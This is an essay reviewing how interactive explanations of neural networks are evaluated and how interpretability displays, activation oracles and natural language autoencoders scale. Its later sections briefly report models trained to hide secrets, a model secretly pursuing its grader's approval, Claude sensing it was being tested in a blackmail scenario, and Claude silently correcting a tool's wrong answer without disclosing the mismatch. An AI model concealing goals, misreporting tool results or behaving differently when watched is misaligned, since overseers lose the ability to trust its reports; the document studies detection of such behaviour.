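A page with four states would score 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, against a reference with six. Other components compare the connections and the meanings of the labels.

The researchers scored 2,497 explanations of 127 computer science topics, written by six models. People with training in computer science rated 166 of them. Their ratings of interactivity had a correlation of 0.73 with EE-Eval, compared with 0.53 for a model that judged screenshots. Automated tests that operated the page's controls did worst, at −0.60, possibly because they broke more often on complex pages. An author would most need help with misleading explanations, such as those that look attractive but have little worthwhile interaction. On a set of explanations chosen to be misleading, the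 correlation fell to 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

The six models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and two very small open models, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can write. The main gap in the method is that EE-Eval doesn't check whether the content is correct or whether anyone learns from it, and a better model would not fix that. A page that wrongly showed two neurons enclosing the cluster could have the same states and buttons as a correct one and get the same score. AI may save an author most of the hours spent on code, but someone who understands the network still has to try the controls and check that the figure is right.

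## Testing whether interactive explanations teach more than text or video

To test what an interactive explanation teaches, researchers have to compare its users with people who studied the same subject another way. For explanations of neural networks, the evidence comes from a few controlled experiments, and two of the most detailed support different conclusions. Designers often assume that interactivity helps. In proposing EE-Eval, for example, Wang and colleagues wrote that learners in science and engineering gain more from interactive models than from static material.

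### Two experiments, two winners

Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer, the browser tool that runs GPT-2 on the user's own text. It draws each token's list of numbers as a band that flows from left to right through the model, splitting at attention and rejoining afterwards. Clicking on a component shows the arithmetic inside it. In an early test, 145 people tried both the tool and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. Some didn't know what to look at first, so the designers added a 20-page guide on a card in the corner. The card explains one idea at a time, highlights the matching part of the figure and suggests what to click or change.

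The participants in the main experiment, recruited online, wanted to learn how AI generates text but said they knew little about it. Each was randomly assigned to study with the tool, a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or videos from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. After up to 45 minutes of study, everyone took the same closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions, including one on what the query, key and value do in attention. The 30 tool users got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

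Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2020) got a less favorable result for *exploRNN*, a tool that teaches recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed each step's output back in at the next. Users train a small network in the browser on simple data such as a sine wave, and can zoom in on a single cell to see how its memory changes. The 37 participants were students at the end of a deep-learning course who already knew about ordinary networks. Nineteen were randomly assigned to use the tool, and the other 18 to read a text with figures and formulas that covered the same information. An expert then marked their answers to 11 open questions.

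| Measure | Text | exploRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, four questions | 79.75% | 63.25% |
| Comprehension, four questions | 65.00% | 65.50% |
| Transfer to new problems, three questions | 58.00% | 68.33% |
| Perceived difficulty of the content | 61.51% | 48.82% |
| Willingness to use the material, out of 5 | 3.27 | 4.35 |

Students answered recall questions, such as naming the algorithm that trains recurrent networks; comprehension questions, such as explaining a formula; and transfer questions, such as how to judge whether a network had continued a poem correctly. Bäuerle and colleagues had predicted that the tool would do better than the text on all three kinds of question, but they reported a significant advantage for the text on recall and no significant difference on the other two.

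### How firm the results are

The evidence for the recall result is weaker than the paper reports. The printed p-value is 0.028, but the test statistic, F(1,34) = 3.91, corresponds to a p of about 0.056 if differences in either direction count, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The printed value is half of this, as it would be in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in a direction chosen beforehand. But the researchers had predicted the opposite result, so a one-sided test of their prediction would give about 0.97. When differences in either direction count, the p-value for their finding that the content seemed easier with the tool also rises above the threshold, from 0.029 to about 0.058. The p-value for the tool's advantage in reducing the extra effort caused by poor presentation stays just below it, at 0.045.

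The tool's ten-point lead on transfer is no more reliable. The paper's abstract calls exploRNN "particularly helpful for deeper understanding", but the study was too small to detect a moderate difference. If transfer scores varied about as much as recall scores, a study this size would need a true gap of about 26 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 69.54 points for the text group's transfer scores, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Even if half the students had scored 0 and half 100, the standard deviation would be only about 51.

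Motivation may explain some of the text group's better recall. That group scored higher on one part of a motivation questionnaire (p = 0.02), though not significantly higher overall (p = 0.11). Students with higher overall scores remembered more. Bäuerle and colleagues adjusted the recall comparison for the overall score, which probably removes some of this advantage but perhaps not all.

Cho and colleagues also used one-sided tests, but their result was in the direction they had predicted. Doubling their p-values gives about 0.042, which is still below the threshold. A bigger concern is that they excluded 38 of their 128 participants after assigning them to groups. Some had failed simple questions about the material, while others had rushed the quiz or spent no more than five minutes studying. The questions differed between groups, and one for tool users was about the range of the temperature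 slider.

Such checks make sense for an online study, but they can undo the random assignment. Suppose two explanations are equally good and each has 40 readers, of whom 30 would score 70% and 10 would score 40%. If one group's check removes all ten readers who would score 40% and the other's removes ten people at random, the averages become 70% and about 62.5%, a gap caused entirely by the checks.

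In a later experiment, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (*PatchLens*, 2026) compared Transformer Explainer with a new tool of their own. Transformer Explainer's users scored 1.22 points higher on a 13-question test, but the difference was not statistically significant. It shrank by more than half, to 0.54 points, when the researchers put back six people they had excluded.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. Cho and colleagues limited their quiz to ideas that all three resources covered, which was fair to the blog and the videos. But two of the three instructors who helped set the learning objectives had co-authored the tool's paper. One question asked how temperature affects the generated text, and only the tool's users could adjust temperature with a slider. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between people but not for the choice of these seven questions, so another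 seven might have given a different result.

The exploRNN text matched the tool's content, so that experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the format. Cho and colleagues used a blog post from a top search result and a video series with over 7.5 million views, after removing the parts that were irrelevant to the quiz. Beginners would probably find these explanations for themselves, so the study is a better guide to what a beginner should use, but its design can't separate the effect of interaction from other differences between a tool and a video.

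Both teams evaluated tools they had built themselves. They also tested people right after the session, so neither study measured how much people remembered a week later.

### Audience, guidance and questions

The two results may not conflict, because exploRNN's sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either format. If the difference is real, one likely reason is the audience. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that practice in finding terms and formulas in a text helped their students, who were near the end of a technical course. The beginners in the other study had less background, and some who read the blog or watched the videos complained of too many charts and technical terms at once.

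Guidance may matter even more. Transformer Explainer's users rated the 20-page guide as its most useful feature. exploRNN also opens with a series of introductory dialogs, but many further explanations appear only when the user clicks for them. Its users had to decide when they had seen enough, whereas people reading the text could see where it ended. Bäuerle and colleagues suspect that some users stopped too soon because they overestimated what they knew. But the average study times were similar, at about 41 minutes with the tool and 44 with the text.

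The guide and the picture may have taught Transformer Explainer's users more than experimenting did. In the original study, 26 of the tool's 30 users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features. But when Lincroft and colleagues logged what 29 other people typed into it, nine never ran a prompt and only one wrote a prompt from scratch. Of the group's 27 different prompts, 26 only added words to the default sentence. The group still answered 67% of the test questions correctly. The log recorded only prompts, so they may have learned from using the sliders or opening components.

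The questions also differed. A person can use exploRNN without knowing the name of the training algorithm, and one student said that was why they had forgotten it. Most questions in the transformer quiz were about what components do. Tool users did significantly better than blog readers on questions about how the model turns scores into a choice of word, a process they could adjust with the tool's controls. They did comparatively badly on questions about the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive elements.

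An experiment in mathematics somewhat supports the idea that interaction helps people explain how something works more than it helps them reproduce it. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) linked written proofs to versions in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The reader chooses a number, and each step of the proof shows the calculation for that number.

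One of their theorems is that x² − 1 is never prime when x is an integer above 2, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1). For x = 5, this gives 4 × 6 = 24, but for x = 2 it gives 1 × 3 = 3, which is prime because one factor is 1. A reader who moves the slider to 2 sees which step fails and can work out why the theorem excludes 2. Readers can also click on part of a step to see which earlier steps it depends on.

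Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair with a written proof and the chatbot Gemini, for 15 minutes each. They then answered five questions about each pair from memory. On four of the questions, their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after using the tool and 1.67 after using the written proof and chatbot. For the remaining question, they described a proof in their own words. An instructor who didn't know which version a student had used preferred the descriptions written after using the tool in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other.

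The tool did not help students put the scrambled steps of a proof back in order. They placed 59% of the steps correctly after using it and 64% after using the chatbot, a difference that was not significant. This result is a little like exploRNN's, where the tool group did worst on recall.

The mathematics result has other possible explanations. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples in the tool but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, so the benefit may come from how quickly the tool let them try things. Some of the benefit may also come from how students wrote their descriptions. The instructor praised one for its exact notation, and the tool had shown students worked equations at every step. The comparison also doesn't show how either group would have done with only pencil and paper.

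Language models may be especially hard to teach or test. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive explanations with static versions of the same content. Interaction improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on language models fell in every group, even among people who had no tutorial, which suggests that part of the problem was the test. By contrast, users of TransforLearn, an earlier interactive tutorial on transformers, answered most conceptual questions more accurately than blog readers.

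### Feeling sure and being right

In the study of Transformer Explainer, people who watched the videos rated their understanding about as high as tool users did, but scored significantly lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted to having forgotten the details by the time of the quiz. Cho and colleagues suspect that a smooth narrative gives people a false sense of understanding. They suggest that trying things out may correct it, because users see at once when the model does something they didn't expect.

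PatchLens casts doubt on that suggestion. It is the more hands-on of the two tools and lets beginners use two research techniques on large language models. One translates the model's intermediate state at each layer into the closest words. The other copies a state from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. For example, a user can drag a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the model then places the Colosseum in Paris.

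Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts. PatchLens users found the session less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did and rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), but they answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). A quarter of this gap came from one question whose answer options all mentioned the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens lessons leave out.

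PatchLens may have taught less, although the scores do not establish this. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have had no reason to suspect it. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Self-ratings can therefore give some indication of who learned more from the same explanation, but they are a poor way to choose between two explanations.

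Studies in other subjects have found similar gaps between students' impressions and their measured learning. In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026), students in a computing course who used algorithm visualizations gained more confidence than the other groups. The visualization group averaged 5.42 on the quiz, while the group whose confidence rose least averaged 5.55. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention e-Proofs, annotated videos that students liked but that did not improve measured comprehension.

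Some newer evaluations still rely mainly on what users report. *NeuroViz* (2026) compares a tool for teaching how networks train with six others on usability, mental workload and trust. Its stated objectives do not include testing how much users learn.

### Learners and researchers

Participants in these experiments were learning established facts from displays whose designers had decided what they should notice, so the results don't show that interactive displays help researchers investigate an unknown model. A researcher has to choose what to look at without knowing whether there is anything to find, and can't use a quiz to check whether the resulting explanation is correct. Someone could answer every question about transformers correctly and still be unable to predict what a particular attention head will do.

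Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where they taught 13 philosophy graduate students to read a language model's intermediate states as words, then let them explore their own questions. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found signs of something interesting. One looked for gender stereotypes by giving the model a list of word pairs such as "actor: actress" and asking it to complete the pair for "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student still couldn't see how to draw firm conclusions about the model from such results. The students could find patterns but needed help designing experiments to test whether those patterns were general.

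### A better test

A better experiment would have three groups. The first would use the full interactive explanation, the second would get the same words and pictures with the controls switched off, and the third would use the best existing text or video. Comparing the first two would show what interaction adds, which neither study of Transformer Explainer can do. Comparing the first and third would show whether the new explanation is worth using.

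People who did not build the tool should write the questions, using only terms that every group has seen. The questions should cover names, explanations, and predictions, such as what would happen to the output if an attention head attended to a different word. Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer, so that researchers can see whether an explanation makes people confident when they are wrong.

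A short test before the session would show how much each person learned from it. *VIS-Ground* (2026) measured learning this way and reports average gains of 47.9 percentage points for interactive videos and 32.1 for ordinary ones. With only seven people in the analysis, one or two unusual results could have changed the comparison.

Participants should take another test at least a week later. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) showed that a delayed test is practical. In that study, 60 high-school students received either a textbook chapter about the brain or an interactive version made by Google's AI, and 58 completed a further test three to seven days later. The interactive group averaged 4.7 out of 6 and the textbook group 4.0 (two-sided p of about 0.06). The interactive group also studied for about nine minutes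 longer on average and had quizzes built into the material, so the result does not show that interactive figures helped. A better study would give every group the same practice questions, and either fix the study time or report how it differed.

The sample needs to be much larger than in most of these experiments. With 61 people, Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 2.20 questions out of 13. Detecting a difference of 1.1 questions would take about four times as many people, or around 240 for two groups and 360 for three. Researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance and use two-sided tests. They should check attention before assigning people to groups, and report results both for everyone they assigned and for those who followed the instructions.

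A final stage could test whether the lesson helps with real investigation. Participants would explore an unfamiliar attention head in a viewer, then predict how it would respond to new sentences. The researchers would already have run those sentences through the model. They could also include a head with no clear pattern, to see who invents an explanation.

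## Keeping displays usable as models grow

An expert can spend an afternoon studying one attention head or one attribution graph, but a large model has millions of things to look at. Displays could become less useful as models grow if individual units become harder to interpret, if there are too many of them to look through, or if each display takes too much expert work to understand. Most remedies now use a second language model to do some of the interpretation.

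### Whether bigger networks have less readable units

It was once reasonable to hope that larger networks would be easier to interpret. If networks pack several features into one neuron because they have too few neurons, larger networks should do so less. In 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested this with the two-choice prediction task on nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

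More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on networks with more weights or more training data, and they did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old. Generated images were less useful than photographs for every network tested with both.

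The 80% also depends on easy questions, because the query photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and with generated images it fell close to chance. In a set of a million photographs, about 10,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile does, so someone who has studied nine of the strongest has seen very little of what the unit does. A unit's high score on the easy questions also did not reliably predict that people would still understand it on the harder ones.

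The largest network in the study was smaller than the smallest GPT-2, and the study looked at single channels and neurons, not at features from a sparse autoencoder. The results show that scaling up did not automatically produce readable units in that generation of vision models, but they don't show whether this holds for current language models.

### Scoring units without people

The researchers estimated that extending the test to GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. At that price, testing ten million features in a larger model would cost around $36 million. They published their data so that others could develop automatic scores, but the two measures they tried themselves, how concentrated a unit's activation was within a photograph and how rarely the unit fired, did not predict how well people understood it.

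For language models, the usual substitute is to have one model describe a unit and another judge the description. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, scored "signals" this way. A signal is information written by an earlier component that makes an attention head attend to a particular token. One model described each signal from the 40 contexts where it was strongest. A second model was given 20 of those contexts mixed with 20 random ones and marked which fitted the description. The signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted significantly more of the strong contexts than the random ones.

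The middle columns below convert the median scores for each model into numbers of contexts.

| Model | Strong contexts accepted | Random contexts accepted | Signals counted as interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 31% |

The descriptions fit the strong contexts about equally well in all three models. In Gemma they also fit most of the random contexts, so their main fault was vagueness. A gap of 17 to 9 would arise by chance about 1% of the time, and a gap of 16 to 12 about 15% of the time.

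Gemma may be harder to describe because it is more than ten times the size of the other two models. However, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are similar in size and still differ by 13 points, so training or design must matter too. Three models on one task can't separate these causes. There is better evidence that enlarging the set of features makes them less reliable, since Tian and colleagues found that features in a very large sparse autoencoder more often fail to activate on text that should activate them.

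### Ten million feature pages

Reading the pages of ten million features at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Nobody attempts this, so in practice a tool determines what a person sees.

Filtering by prompt removes the most features, since very few of a transcoder's millions are active on any one token. Franco and colleagues filter further with a program that lists what earlier components contribute to an attention head's attention to a token. The program removes the most influential contributions one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold, and only the removed ones become edges in the graph. For one task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb, and the graph doesn't trace what caused an MLP to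 produce its output.

Grouping can reduce the number of graphs as well as their size. Franco and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They wrote 3,000 variations and traced a graph for each one that the model completed correctly. The distance between two graphs is the share of their combined connections that appear in only one of them. If one graph has connections a, b and c and another has b, c and d, two of the four connections (a and d) appear in only one graph, so the distance is 0.5. The program clusters the graphs by this distance and picks the most typical graph in each cluster.

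In GPT-2 Small, the graphs formed two clean clusters, depending on which name came first, so someone could learn a lot from two graphs instead of thousands. In Pythia-160M, the clusters depended on the wording of the sentence. In Gemma-2 2B, the boundaries were blurred, and several clusters varied in both name order and wording. A "typical" graph represents its cluster less well there, and readers can't tell this from the graph alone. A viewer could at least show the typical graph's average distance to the others in its cluster.

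HeadVis and SAEfarer let researchers search by a metric, which works when they know what to measure. A metric can also miss things; for example, the induction score misses rhymes.

### Annotating a graph for five cents

A person can take one to two hours to sort the features of even a well-chosen graph into named supernodes. Patel and colleagues gave this job to GPT-5 mini. It describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, merges duplicates, and drops irrelevant groups. This costs about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with around 585.

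Researchers tested the pipeline on 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half of them asking about countries instead of states. It produced a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed features for that place that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Setting the intermediate supernode to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling it raised it, so the groups affected the answer as well as having plausible names. But researchers already knew what to look for in these graphs.

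On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, a judge model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a given supernode. It was right 81% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. This test probably favors the pipeline, which forms its groups from the same kind of description that the judge reads. People also consider where a feature sits in the graph and what it influences, which the pipeline does not use. When the judge instead matched text examples to supernodes, both kinds of group scored 82%. Two other judge models produced roughly the same ordering, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but any bias built into the test would remain.

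The low price makes it possible to search many graphs for surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them for interesting structure, and read the ten selected this way, two of which they found interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

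Two finds in an hour or two of reading is a good result, but Patel and colleagues do not report how many of the 990 graphs that the judge rejected were interesting. Reading a random sample of them would give a rough estimate. Even if a random sample of 50 contained nothing of interest, up to about 6% of the rest, or nearly 60 graphs, could still be worth reading.

### Coherent groups that explain nothing

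A judge's score can miss whether groups reflect how a model computes its answer, as a test on arithmetic showed. Earlier circuit tracing had found that a language model adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems to see whether it would find these paths. Instead, it produced groups such as "digit tokens", "plus signs" and "year digits". A judge model classified only 12 of the 1,885 group names as referring to any arithmetic mechanism.

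The groups still scored well. On 20 of these graphs, the judge matched a feature to its group 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Features that all respond to digits belong together, and a judge can recognise that without learning anything about how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything. A dashboard that tracked only the score would therefore make these failed annotations look successful.

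Patel and colleagues describe two methods that instead group features by what they do. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, clusters neurons with similar attribution patterns. A method by Birardi and Paulo has a language model write new prompts related to the original one, then groups features that respond similarly to them. Either method could in principle separate digit features that have similar descriptions but play different roles in the sum. The arithmetic problems would be a good test for both, because the answer is at least partly known.

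Researchers also use language models to help choose what printed figures show. Franco and colleagues say that Claude helped them reduce their annotated graphs to the readable figures in their paper by summarising the most important paths. They also published the interactive graphs so that readers could check what the figures leave out. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions in the printed figures, because the researchers wanted the best wording for a few examples. The scores in the table above are for descriptions by a version of DeepSeek-R1. Gemini's descriptions may well be better, but the published scores don't measure them.

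### Asking a model about activations

Some tools skip the picture and answer in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, usually the one it was copied from. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, save activations from the model under study and write a question with a placeholder for each one. After the oracle's second layer, the program combines each saved activation **v** with the oracle's own activation **h** at the placeholder:

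**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|

The bars stand for length. If **h** is (3, 4) and **v** is (0, 2), their lengths are 5 and 2, and the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1), or (3, 9). The rescaling gives every saved activation, wherever it came from, the same length as the oracle's own activation.

The oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about another model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words before or after the saved activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on models trained to keep secrets. One set hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. On a second task, involving secret instructions, the lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

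An oracle's answer can be fluent but invented. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix problems that Jakkli and colleagues had reported, including false details and answers too vague to be wrong. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, so the researcher may learn nothing from a correct answer that they couldn't learn by reading the text. Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning, using activations from the earlier part and avoiding questions that the earlier text would answer. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their measure of avoiding invented details from about 69% to 85%.

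They also found that asking the same question several times helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 questions, that leaves about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discards more than 280 cases that a single answer would have got right. Repetition doesn't catch mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

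Some oracles answer "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question. In a test for flattery, one of them was right only half the time, but ranking cases by the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" would put a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one 83% of the time. Interfaces should therefore show this gap alongside the answer, because the answer alone leaves out most of the evidence.

### Turning activations into paragraphs

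A researcher has to ask an oracle a question, and may not know what to ask. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have a model describe an activation without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's post for general readers, motivates the method by noting that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have taught researchers a lot but "don't speak for themselves".

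A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, measured as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A value of 0.7 means the text contains enough information to remove 70% of the error, but is missing the rest of the activation.

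This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Without a suitable start, some early runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. Like the learned prior in feature visualization, this makes the output legible but may mix in another model's idea of a sensible explanation. Rewording the paragraphs, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so they don't seem to contain a secret code.

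An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The paragraphs mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which might have suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. With an oracle, a researcher would probably have needed to guess the cause already to ask the right question.

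The paragraphs also contained false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, they named a source that the passage never mentions. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

Summarising activations in words doesn't solve the problem of quantity either. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering each token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of explanation. Somebody has to choose which activations to read, or have another model summarise the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per response when they looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In a test involving blackmail, this method found suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in its written response.

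### Checking a model's summary of a model

A reader who relies on a summary loses some of the evidence. A feature's page shows text examples, and one that doesn't fit can make the reader doubt the description. A verbalizer's paragraph comes without examples, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. Readers can check the paragraph's claims about the input against the text. The most important claims are about what the model was representing, and error rates for claims about the input don't directly apply to them.

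Repetition also helps in judging claims, because those that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. Another check is to delete a sentence and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, the sentence probably described something in the activation. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

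Changing the model's activations provides stronger evidence. Claude had read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the paragraphs suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the paragraphs to describe a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added the difference at sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhyme, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time and some results were odd.

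That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made mice more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and used the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit changed only how the explanation described the reward. This is better evidence that the explanation reflected something the model was using. However, the starting behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not readily reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

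A different kind of display can provide an independent check. In one test, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The paragraphs suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the question. The two methods work differently enough that their agreement is stronger evidence than a second opinion from another language model would be.

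Omissions from a summary are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that secretly tried to please the system grading it. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this motive without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them do so. The natural language autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. Versions trained on a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but never mentioned the motive. Someone who read only those descriptions would have had a fluent, partly correct account with no sign that the motive was missing.

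Designers can build the available checks into the display. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a display that lists each claim with a verdict on whether the text supports it, how often it recurs, and how much removing it harms the reconstruction. In Franco and colleagues' viewer, clicking on a connection opens the contexts behind its description. In a sentence about Jack and Kelly, one connection is labeled "second element in a parallel pair", which seems to fit the two names. Many of its strongest contexts are computer code with pairs such as ballX and ballY. Seeing these, a reader can decide whether the label still makes sense for people's names, and can test it on a sentence with three names.
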